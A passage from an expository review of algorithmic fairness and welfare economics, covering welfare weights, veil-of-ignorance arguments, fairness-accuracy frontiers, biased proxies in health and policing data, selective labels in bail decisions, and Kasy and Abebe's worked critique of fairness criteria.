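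Suppose one decision boundary gives average welfare of 10 in one group and 6 in the other, and the only way to halve the gap is to use a less accurate boundary that lowers these averages to 7 and 5. Someone who always prefers the smaller gap has to choose the less accurate boundary, even though it leaves both groups worse off. Hu and Chen point out that this violates the *Pareto principle*, under which a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

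Hu and Chen also used the algorithm to work backwards from a decision rule to the welfare weights it implies. Any rule that minimises errors implies such weights, because it treats errors about some people as more important than errors about others. Even a college that has never discussed weights has adopted some, and researchers can calculate them and ask whether anyone would defend them.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues demonstrate this more concretely with survey and laboratory data for 18,000 American adults. Early detection helps people with diabetes, but screening takes patients' time and money. Medical research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. At that threshold, doctors would screen 93 per cent of Asian patients, 90 per cent of Hispanic patients, 88 per cent of Black patients and 76 per cent of White patients. Each of three common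 fairness constraints makes the decisions worse.

| Constraint | Effect on Asian patients | Effect on White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore race and ethnicity | Nearly 14% miss a screening that would benefit them | About 9% have a screening that is not worth its cost to them |
| Equal screening rates | Threshold rises to about 2.5% | Threshold falls to about 1% |
| Equal false negative rates | Threshold rises to 2.5% | Threshold falls to 0.9% |

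A model that ignores race estimates a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk of diabetes at 1.15 per cent, too low to recommend screening, although the real risk for such patients is close to 2 per cent. Requiring equal false negative rates would mean missing 0.7 per cent of people with diabetes among both White and Asian patients. Without that requirement, doctors would miss 1.7 per cent of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes. The requirement would help some White patients with diabetes, but only by screening many others at low risk, and more Asian patients with diabetes would go undetected.

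Welfare weights would not change the best threshold here, because the same patient receives the benefit and bears the burden. Doubling the weight on Asian patients doubles both, so the best threshold stays at 1.5 per cent. A planner has reason to set group-specific thresholds when places are scarce, as at the college, or when someone else bears the burden. Neither is true in the diabetes example, which makes it an unusually easy case against the constraints.

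Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that people might still prefer to ignore race. Some think treating patients according to race is wrong in itself, and others worry that it encourages the belief that races differ biologically. Neither objection depends on the screening results, but the second concerns another kind of consequence that a complete measure of welfare would have to include.

The results of Nilforoshan and colleagues on causal criteria belong to the same line of research. They describe the value of admitting an applicant with features x to a college as

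u(x) = E[Y1 | X = x] + b if the applicant is from an underrepresented group, and E[Y1 | X = x] if not

where Y1 is 1 if the applicant would graduate after being admitted, and b is a bonus for diversity. In the earlier admissions example, a bonus of 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.6 would give the same thresholds as a weight of 1.5. People disagree about the size of b. But when Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that a causally fair admissions policy almost always has a better alternative, they meant better for everyone who values graduation and either values diversity or is neutral about it. Their argument therefore needs no agreement about the weights. It does not reach people who think that a college should satisfy the criterion whatever the results, and it ignores any effect that a diverse class has on its members' chances of graduating.

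### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

One way to defend a fairness constraint would be to show that people would choose it if they did not know which group they would belong to. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both used this *veil of ignorance* to think about a just society. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, apply it to algorithms. Someone behind the veil has a chance p of ending up in each group g, where average well-being is U(g), and wants to maximise

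the sum over all groups of p(g)·φ(U(g))

If φ is a straight line, only average well-being matters, as in Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If φ is concave, the person dislikes the risk of landing in the worse-off group, so an equal society is worth more than an unequal one with the same average. If the person is extremely averse to risk, only the worst-off group counts, as Rawls proposed.

Liang and Lu consider a hospital that knows only which of two equal-sized groups each patient belongs to. Most of group 1 need a treatment and most of group 0 do not. Suppose the majority is 80 per cent in both. If the hospital treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, it makes the right decision for 80 per cent of each group. Anyone behind the veil would choose this rule, however much they disliked inequality, because it gives both groups the same good prospects.

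The rule violates equalised odds, since patients who need the treatment always get it in group 1 and never in group 0. To satisfy the criterion, the hospital would have to treat the same share of both groups, because it cannot tell patients within a group apart. If it treated half of each group by lottery, 50 per cent of patients in each would get the right decision. If it treated everyone, the right decision would go to 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0. The average is 50 per cent whatever share it treats. Liang and Lu show that the loss from the constraint grows as φ becomes more concave, so the people behind the veil who care most about equality between groups have the most reason to reject the constraint.

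A defender of equalised odds could point to the fifth of group 0 who need the treatment and have no chance of getting it. Behind the veil, their loss counts the same as any other wrong decision, even though the hospital turned them away because of their group. The two approaches disagree about whether that reason matters in itself.

Liang and Lu prove that the conflict arises under demographic parity, equalised odds and the two conditions that equalise only one kind of error. They compare a designer who maximises some measure of accuracy under one of these constraints with a designer who chooses behind the veil and does not think the same decision is best for everyone. For any two such designers, there is some population for which they choose different rules. In other populations they may agree. If 80 per cent of both groups needed the treatment, for example, both designers could treat everyone.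 Liang and Lu conclude that the constraints need a new justification, which is a weaker claim than saying that they have none.

They also put both designers into one formula that rewards accuracy and subtracts a penalty for unfairness. For the designer who imposes a constraint, the penalty for any violation is infinite. For the designer behind the veil, the penalty grows with the difference in well-being between groups. An institution could choose something in between, such as a penalty that rises with the gap in error rates but allows a small gap when removing it would greatly reduce accuracy.

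### The fairness–accuracy frontier

An institution that doesn't want to commit to weights can first find out which combinations of results are possible. Gans describes a framework by Liang, Lu, Xiaosheng Mu and Keiji Okumura that plots each algorithm by its average errors in group 0 and group 1. The *frontier* contains the algorithms for which no alternative lowers one group's error without raising the other's. Each point on it is the best choice for some pair of weights on the two groups' errors.

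Whether an institution must accept higher error rates for both groups to make them equal depends on how informative the features are. Suppose the algorithm that is best for group 0 has error rates of 10 per cent in group 0 and 20 per cent in group 1, while the one that is best for group 1 has error rates of 20 per cent in group 0 and 10 per cent in group 1. A third algorithm might have an error rate of 14 per cent in both groups. Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura call such features *group-balanced*. With these features, the institution can equalise error rates without choosing an algorithm that is worse for both groups than another it could have used.

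The features are *group-skewed* if they predict better for one group whichever algorithm the institution chooses. For example, medical records may be more accurate for rich patients than for poor ones. If the best algorithm for poor patients has error rates of 15 per cent for the rich and 20 per cent for the poor, the fairest algorithm might have an error rate of 22 per cent for both. Choosing the fairest algorithm would harm poor patients as well as rich ones, and improving poor patients' records would be a better response.

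The framework also helps with disputes about which features to allow, such as whether colleges should see test scores. If a college can see which group each applicant belongs to, banning the scores only discards information useful for both groups. If it can't, the scores may improve its predictions much more for one group than for the other, and a designer who cares about equality might prefer to ban them. Equity irrelevance doesn't cover this second case, because it assumes that the planner may use group membership.

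*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides statistical tests of whether an algorithm lies on the frontier and how far it is from the fairest point. These tests could matter in court, where a company may claim that a fairer algorithm would be less accurate.

Gans concludes that accurate prediction with group-specific thresholds is at least as good as any constrained algorithm, because a planner free to choose any rule could copy the constrained algorithm's decisions and would depart from them only to increase welfare. But this argument judges both approaches by the planner's own welfare function, so someone who values the constraint for its own sake need not accept the conclusion. Gans also expects the economic approach to make institutions state their values openly instead of hiding them inside a technical definition of fairness, though this depends on the institution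 publishing its weights.

Two papers from 2026 extend the frontier by considering each party's interests separately. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) give separate utilities to the decision-maker, the people it decides about and a social planner who compares groups. In German credit data, they found that policies with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when judged by these utilities. The amount of utility a lender gave up for fairness also depended on how fairness was defined. With group-specific policies, the lender could do nearly as well as possible for the worse-off group and still keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility, but it kept less than 75 per cent if it removed the difference between the groups entirely. Gupta and colleagues therefore want the people involved to see the possible trade-offs before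 they choose a definition.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered all possible decision rules instead of one family of algorithms. They proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between fairness and performance come from applying thresholds, which may differ between groups, to each person's predicted chance of success. The result holds however engineers build the algorithm. In one of their examples, an algorithm without access to group membership still behaved as if it used separate thresholds.

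Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so the institution accepts people with a low chance of success and rejects people with a high one. Under predictive parity, for example, if one group's borrowers repay more often than the other's, a bank can close the gap by rejecting that group's safest applicants. Few people would call this fair to those applicants, but predictive parity allows it because it compares only group averages.

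Gupta and colleagues found that lotteries could beat fixed thresholds when the aim was to reduce differences between groups. Their result seems to conflict with that of Wilms and Heitz because they compared lotteries with rules that accept everyone above a threshold, while Wilms and Heitz also allow upper limits. An institution that finds upper limits unacceptable may therefore have a reason to use a lottery.

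### Who sets the weights

The welfare approach makes the weights explicit but leaves open who should choose them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tried asking the public. They simulated a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates, and where missing one can lead to jail. The city has $10,000 for free rides, but Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Giving Black residents about 30 per cent of the rides would get the most additional people to court, 730. Giving them half the rides would get 710 additional people there.

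When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues gave 144 Americans a similar choice, only 19 per cent chose the policy that minimised jail overall. The most common choice was to match the make-up of the population, but many people wanted Black residents to receive more than half the rides, and the average answer was 55 per cent. Such a survey can inform a decision, but someone still has to decide how to combine differing answers and whom to ask, since people with court dates might answer differently from the public.

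The planner also has to know what to weight. Rambachan and colleagues' formula multiplies the weight by merit, M. In their hiring example, the planner values output more when a Black worker produces it, and the worker's income does not appear. In an appendix, they justify the formula by treating M as the person's gain in well-being from being selected. The planner should then predict who would gain most from the job, and productivity may not predict this well. Group weights are also crude, because they treat rich and poor members of a disadvantaged group the same. The result still holds if the weights depend on other features, such as income, but the planner then needs a separate threshold for each combination of features.

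Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agreement about the goal. They cite an algorithm that produced large racial disparities when it selected American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Cost may have been a convenient but poor measure of health, in which case the remedy is a better measure. Or hospitals and insurers may have cared about cost itself, in which case the algorithm did what they wanted and no social planner was setting its goal.

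They therefore also consider a regulator who faces private firms, some of them prejudiced in Becker's sense. When people make the hiring decisions, allowing firms to use more features improves their predictions but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out a group. The regulator cannot tell which firms are prejudiced or which features predict productivity. If firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training method and decision rule, the regulator can check both. The best policy is then to allow every feature that predicts productivity and to require firms with the same prediction function to apply the same hiring rule, which eliminates discrimination in their model.

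This regulator has a much easier task than the planner because the model assumes that the groups are equally productive on average when their other features are the same. The model also assumes that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination, with no extra weight on the disadvantaged group, and that firms and society care about the same measure of merit. If an insurer wants low costs and the public wants good health, full disclosure would reveal the disagreement, but the regulator would still need the authority to change the insurer's objective.

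## From 2019: testing real systems when records are incomplete

Applying equalised odds, predictive parity or calibration to a real system requires a record of merit, M. Such records are often poor. They may contain a stand-in for the trait that matters, such as an arrest instead of a crime, or leave out everyone who received a particular decision. From 2019, researchers with unusually good access to hospital and court records measured how much these problems distort fairness tests and found ways to recover some of the missing information.

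### Medical cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so algorithms help to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. It compared the algorithm's scores with the health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

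At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a doctor or take time off work, and discrimination or distrust may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates Black patients' need. The algorithm did not use race, so it satisfied fairness through unawareness, but this did not prevent the gap.

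The score was nearly calibrated if M is cost but not if M is illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who had only the insurance claims would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many places were at stake. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, but a real algorithm would need to predict them. The researchers therefore trained three new algorithms, again without using race, that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

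| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. This change is much smaller than the one in the simulation, but closer to what a hospital could achieve in practice.

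Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected for the scores' errors only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combined index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

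### Arrests in place of crime

Police records have a similar weakness, because they depend on what officers choose to investigate. Suppose 30 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a crime, and the police arrest 20 of the offenders in one group and 10 in the other. The recorded base rates are 20 and 10 per cent, although the true rate is 30 per cent in both. A risk score that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group twice as risky, and a calibration test that uses the same arrests will not reveal the mistake.

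Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, examine a further problem, which is that police records cover only the people officers decided to stop. Suppose the police see 100 White and 100 Black people. Ten in each group are involved in a serious incident, and the police stop all of them and use force against four in each group. The police also stop 30 Black people for behaviour they would ignore in a White person, and use force against three of them.

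The police saw equal numbers of Black and White people and used force against seven Black people and four White people. Three of those Black people would have gone on their way if they had been White. In the records, however, the police used force in 4 of 10 stops of White people (40 per cent) and 7 of 40 stops of Black people (17.5 per cent), so an analyst would conclude that they were harsher towards White people.

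Adding more details about each stop may not solve this, because the records never show whom the police let pass. The missing information is a count, by race, of everyone the police see, which hardly any data set contains. Knox and colleagues instead calculate a range of possible effects from an estimate of how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the person had been White. The range depends on further assumptions, such as that the police never stop a White person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. They also show that, under reasonable assumptions, Becker's outcome test gives a minimum for the share of stops of minority civilians that happened because of race.

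### Misconduct that nobody can observe

A court deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A defendant in jail can do neither, so the court observes this outcome, M, only for the people it releases. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a judge releases six of ten defendants and detains four. A researcher wants to test an algorithm that flags some of the ten as high risk. The table shows what each defendant did or would have done.

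| Defendants | Would not commit misconduct | Would commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Six released | 4, of whom the algorithm flags 0 | 2, of whom it flags 1 |
| Four detained | 1, whom it flags | 3, all of whom it flags |

The researcher can fill in only the row for released defendants. In that row, the algorithm has a false positive rate of 0 out of 4 and a true positive rate of 1 out of 2. Among all ten defendants, the rates are 1 out of 5 and 4 out of 5. The algorithm is therefore better at finding risky defendants than the released cases suggest, but also more likely to flag harmless ones. If judges detain a larger share of one group, more of that group's outcomes are missing, which can distort comparisons between groups.

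The judge's error rates are even less certain. The judge detained one of the five defendants who would have behaved, or 20 per cent. From the records alone, the rate could be anywhere from 0 per cent (0 out of 4), if all the detained defendants were dangerous, to 50 per cent (4 out of 8), if none were.

Lenders' records have a similar gap. Lenders see repayment only from people they accept, so they can compare repayment rates among borrowers, as the outcome test requires, but cannot tell how many of the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

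### Recovering the missing averages

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated judges' error rates without knowing what any particular detained defendant would have done if released. They used 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between November 2008 and November 2013. The courts assigned judges to shifts by rota, so which judge a defendant faced was close to random among people who came before the same court in the same period.

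They define discrimination as the gap between the release rates of White and Black defendants who have the same misconduct potential. With p as the base rate among all defendants, the measure is

Δ = (1 − p) × (gap where M = 0) + p × (gap where M = 1)

Decisions that satisfy equalised odds have a Δ of zero. To calculate it, a researcher needs the release rate among defendants of each race who would commit misconduct, which is

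(share of the group released and committing misconduct) / (base rate of the group)

The court's records give the numerator of this fraction. The denominator is the base rate, which is unknown because it includes detained defendants. Knowing the base rate would also give the release rate among defendants who would behave, so only one number is missing for each race. Because judges are assigned almost at random, this number is the same for every judge.

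If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the base rate. No New York judge did this, but some released a large majority. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 27 per cent for judges who release 70 per cent of a group, 30 per cent for those who release 80 per cent, and 33 per cent for those who release 90 per cent. Extending this linear trend to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a base rate of 36 per cent.

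In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated base rates of 34.6 per cent for White defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants. Combining these with the recorded rates gives the last two rows of the following table.

| Quantity | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Detained | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Estimated base rate | 34.6% | 43.6% |
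| Release rate of those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate of those who would | 59% | 53% |

Black defendants were less likely to be released in both of the last two rows. Averaging the gaps gives a Δ of about 4.7 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between courts and periods, Arnold and colleagues estimated it at 4.2 points, out of a total gap in release rates of 6.8 points. Differences in misconduct risk therefore explain about a third of the total gap, and unequal treatment of equally risky defendants explains the rest. To close the 4.2-point gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants each year. About 87 per cent of the judges treated Black defendants worse by this measure, and the gap was larger among stricter judges.

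The weak point is extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent, which nobody observes. A flexible curve gives the gap of 4.2 points, and a straight line gives 5.4. Without either, misconduct rates among defendants released by judges who release 90 per cent of them put the gap between 4 and 7 points. If the estimated White base rate is right, the gap would disappear only if the Black base rate were 51.6 per cent, which would make the difference in risk between the groups nearly twice the estimate.

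Many earlier studies had compared defendants with similar charges and criminal records. When Arnold and colleagues did the same, the gap they measured shrank by 0.7 points. They prefer not to control for charges and records, because judges can treat equally risky defendants unequally by relying on a feature that is more common in one group, such as a criminal record.

They used a more detailed model of how judges decide and found evidence of both prejudice and statistical discrimination. The outcome test would have missed accurate statistical discrimination, because a judge who uses race to predict misconduct accurately gives up nothing by Becker's measure.

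### Algorithms trained on the same cases

The same approach works for algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on the released defendants to predict misconduct, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They set its threshold to release 73 per cent of defendants, as the judges had. They still lacked the share of each race who would both commit misconduct and be released by the algorithm. Judges had detained some of these people, so the researchers estimated this share by again extending a curve to a release rate of 100 per cent.

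The algorithm recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, larger than the judges' gap. A simpler model, similar to a risk assessment that many courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points.

Most of the algorithm's racial gap in release rates came from defendants who would commit misconduct. The estimates imply that it would release about 65 per cent of White defendants in this group and 49 per cent of Black defendants, so White defendants benefited more often from its mistakes. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A test modelled on equal opportunity, which would look only at these defendants, could have missed the overall gap.

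Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap from released defendants alone, as a researcher without their method would have to. That gap was only 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore distorted this test very little, though nobody could have known that without estimating the missing averages.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; journal publication 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull moved from measuring the gap to removing it. The paper deals with linear risk scores, which are weighted sums of a defendant's features. A feature contributes to the gap if it differs between Black and White defendants who have the same misconduct potential. Suppose 30 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of White defendants with the same potential have an earlier felony conviction, and a conviction adds 15 percentage points to the score. This feature alone raises Black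 defendants' scores by an average of 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points relative to White defendants' scores.

The remedy is to subtract the 0.10 from every Black defendant's value for that feature, do the same for the other features, and train the algorithm on the adjusted data. In New York, a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted algorithm removed this difference and lowered the mean squared error by 12.1 per cent.

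The gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels, although Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch". That correction alone reduced the error by 12.5 per cent, so equalising the scores slightly reduced accuracy. The adjustment also uses each defendant's race explicitly, and the researchers consider its legal standing unclear.

### The goal that a test takes for granted

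These studies can show that decisions depart from a goal only after someone has chosen the goal. Arnold and colleagues assume that judges should release as many defendants as possible while limiting misconduct, which they define as a missed court date or a new arrest. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Counting only missed court dates gave similar results, while counting only arrests for violent crime raised the estimated gap to 6.8 points. If the police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the estimated misconduct rate for Black defendants is too high and the true gap is larger than the main estimate.

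A gap of zero would not have shown that bail in New York was free from discrimination, because misconduct potential may itself reflect heavier policing or unequal access to jobs and housing, which the method takes as given. The method also cannot be used to judge whether the city was right to detain more than a quarter of the defendants in the study.

The type of error the hospital algorithm made depends on what hospitals wanted. Rambachan and colleagues pointed out that cost may have been a poor measure of their goal, or it may have been the goal itself. If it was a poor measure, the predictions were biased against Black patients. If it was the goal, the predictions were accurate and the objection is to the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money. The scores, costs and illnesses in the records are the same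 in both cases.

Obermeyer and colleagues give some reason to doubt that cost is the right target even when the goal is financial. They report that care programmes of this kind mainly prevent the crises that put patients in hospital, and do not lower spending overall. Illness is also an imperfect target, because the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom extra care would help most. Identifying the patients who would benefit requires estimating the programme's effect on each one. The manufacturer's revised index still gave some weight to cost, the algorithm's original objective.

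## 2020 to 2024: Kasy and Abebe's case against fairness criteria

Kasy and Abebe argue that an institution can satisfy most of the leading fairness criteria by pursuing its own goal accurately. Anyone it harms, such as a patient whom a hospital ranks by predicted cost, can then object only to the goal. Kasy and Abebe wrote the argument in 2020 and published it in 2021 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. Kasy extended it in the 2024 review that opens with Lakisha and Jamal.

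### An employer who never makes a mistake

Suppose merit is binary, the cost c lies between 0 and 1, and an employer can tell exactly who will be productive. To maximise profit, it hires every productive applicant and nobody else. Everyone it hires then has M = 1, so

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0] = 1

and the employer satisfies predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe call this Observation 1. This employer would satisfy the criterion even if group 1 had only one productive member and it hired only that person.

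In an appendix, Kasy and Abebe make the same observation about equal opportunity, which they call balance for the positive class. (Kasy later used that name for predictive parity.) An employer with perfect foresight hires all the productive applicants in both groups, so the true positive rate is 1 in each. Hardt and colleagues had presented this as an advantage of their criterion, because it never prevents an employer from hiring exactly the productive applicants. Kasy and Abebe treat it as a defect because, they argue, if only a departure from profit maximisation can count as unfair, the employer's objective becomes the moral standard.

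Kasy and Abebe list three reasons why an employer might still violate predictive parity. It may be prejudiced in Becker's sense, it may have measured merit badly, or it may be unable to predict merit perfectly. Each also costs the employer money compared with perfect foresight. Kasy concludes that the criteria reflect the interests of the owners of capital, and calls presenting them as protection for disadvantaged groups an "ideological sleight of hand".

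Observation 1 alone does not prove that much. A rule against short-changing customers still protects them, even though a shopkeeper who never miscounts will always obey it. The criteria also restrict real employers and lenders, because their predictions are imperfect. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, equalised odds left the lender with about 80 per cent of its maximum profit.

The observation about predictive parity also holds only if merit is binary. Suppose an employer pays each worker £30,000 and predicts everyone's productivity exactly. If the productive applicants would bring in £32,000 each in one group and £40,000 each in the other, the average merit of its hires differs between the groups, so the employer violates predictive parity even though it makes no mistakes. It still treats people of equal merit equally, because its decision depends only on M. The appendix's observation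 therefore holds more generally than the main text's.

### Merit, narrow bracketing and inequality within groups

Kasy and Abebe make three objections to the criteria. One is that anyone who relies on the criteria accepts every inequality that merit can explain, without asking where the differences in merit came from. If bad schools made the members of group 1 less productive, an employer can satisfy predictive parity and still turn the gap in schooling into a gap in pay. They have in mind settings where society produced the differences in both merit and income. The objection has less force for someone who thinks people are largely responsible for their own merit, or that an employer has no duty to repair harm that others did.

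They also call the criteria *narrowly bracketed*, meaning that an auditor who applies them compares only the treatment W within one algorithm. The auditor does not look at outcomes Y in the wider population, where unequal treatment might make up for an earlier disadvantage. For example, the lower cut-off that John's university sets for some groups could narrow a gap in later earnings. A defender could reply that governments should correct such gaps through taxes and schools, and that employers need only avoid adding to them. That reply is more convincing where governments do correct the gaps.

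Kasy and Abebe's remaining objection is that fairness criteria can overlook inequality within groups. Suppose 25 Black men, 25 Black women, 25 White men and 25 White women apply for jobs, and an employer hires all the Black men and all the White women. It has hired half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants, so it satisfies demographic parity for both race and gender even though it hired no Black women. Kasy and Abebe connect this objection to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on women who face racism and sexism together.

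An auditor could catch this employer by comparing smaller groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) links increasingly narrow groups to *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. But comparing groups, however small, does not show how much inequality there is within each one.

In the lecture slides *Fairness and machine learning*, Kasy (2026) separates fairness criteria that have all three limitations from those that have only some.

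| Criterion | Accepts gaps that merit explains? | Looks only at treatment? | Compares only groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional statistical parity | If the chosen features stand in for merit | Yes | Yes |
| Individual fairness | If the distance measures merit | Yes | No |

Kasy and Abebe's objection about merit does not apply to demographic parity, one of the oldest and best-known criteria, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Individual fairness avoids their objection about groups, but it allows any amount of inequality between people who are dissimilar under the chosen distance measure.

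### Three changes that satisfy predictive parity and increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe construct three examples to show that fairness and equality can conflict. In each one, a change makes an employer satisfy predictive parity but also makes outcomes more unequal. They measure inequality by the variance of Y and welfare by the average of Y^γ, where γ is below 1, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has less.

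Kasy and Abebe test only predictive parity, but the same numbers can be used to check each change against the other criteria. The table's third column gives the largest difference between the groups' hiring rates among people of the same merit, which is zero when error rates are equal. The first row uses figures chosen to fit their general case.

| Change | Gap in average merit of those hired | Gap in hiring at equal merit | Gap in hiring rates | Variance of Y |
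|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | 0.2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0.21 |
| End of a hiring subsidy | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.19 → 0.50 |
| Predictive-parity mandate | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 1.23 → 1.61 |

#### Better prediction

An employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, 80 are productive, and in group 1, 60 are. The cost c is 0.5, and the employer can see only which group each person belongs to. Because more than half of each group is productive, the employer hires all 200. This violates predictive parity, since average merit among those hired is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1.

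The employer then buys a test that reveals exactly who is productive. It hires only the 140 productive people, which satisfies predictive parity. The other 60 lose their jobs, 40 of them from group 1. If Y is 1 for someone with a job and 0 for someone without, the variance of Y rises from 0 to 0.21 and average welfare falls from 1 to 0.7. The employer's profit per applicant rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

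The test counts as an improvement only under predictive parity. An employer that hires everyone satisfies demographic parity and has the same true and false positive rates for both groups. After the test, its error rates are still equal, so equalised odds shows no change. But it now hires 80 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1, so demographic parity shows the harm to group 1.

The result also depends on the cost. If c were 0.7, the employer without the test would hire everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. With the test, it would hire 60 people in group 1 and no longer hire 20 of the people in group 0, which lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.21. If c were 0.9, the employer would hire nobody until it had the test. The variance would then rise from 0 to 0.21 because 140 people had gained jobs and nobody had lost one. A rise in variance is therefore not always harmful, which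 is a reason to calculate welfare as well.

#### The end of a hiring subsidy

In the second example, the two groups are the same size, half of each is productive, and the employer can see who is productive. Members of group 0 start with an advantage worth 1, such as savings, and a job adds 1 to anyone's outcome. A government pays the employer 1 for every member of group 1 it hires. Without the subsidy, the employer would hire only the productive people, but the subsidy leads it to hire the unproductive members of group 1 as well.

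| Quarter of the population | Y with the subsidy | Y without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Group 0, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

When the subsidy ends, the unproductive members of group 1, who have no savings, lose their jobs. The variance of Y rises from 3/16 to 1/2, and the gap between the groups' average outcomes doubles from 0.5 to 1. Yet the employer now satisfies predictive parity, equalised odds and demographic parity, all of which it violated before. This is the strongest of the three examples, because an auditor using any of these criteria would approve of the change. The objection about narrow bracketing therefore applies to demographic parity too.

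Kasy and Abebe leave out the people who pay for the subsidy, which costs 0.5 per member of the population, in the same units as Y. If an equal tax on everyone covers this cost, the variance stays at 3/16, because everyone loses the same amount. But if welfare is the average square root of Y, it is 0.84 with the subsidy and the tax, and 0.85 without them. Part of the subsidy becomes extra profit for the employer. If c is 0.5, that profit is 0.375 per member of the population. If the government recovered it through a tax on the employer and taxed everyone equally for the remaining 0.125, welfare with the subsidy would be 1.04, although this figure leaves out the firm's owners. Whether ending the subsidy reduces welfare therefore depends on who was paying for it.

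#### A predictive-parity mandate

The last example has eight applicants, and merit takes more than two values. The four applicants in group 0 have merits of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the four in group 1 have merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cost is 0.7, and the employer can see everyone's merit, so it hires all but the applicant with a merit of 0. Average merit among those hired is 1.5 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. A regulator then requires predictive parity.

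The employer can comply with the smallest loss by rejecting the two people in group 0 with a merit of 1, which raises the average merit of those hired from that group to 2. A person's outcome is their merit, plus 1 if they get the job. Merit counts either way because people who are more productive here also do better elsewhere. The last column of the table shows the results if the cost is 0.5 instead.

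| Applicants | Y before the mandate | Y after, at a cost of 0.7 | Y after, at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
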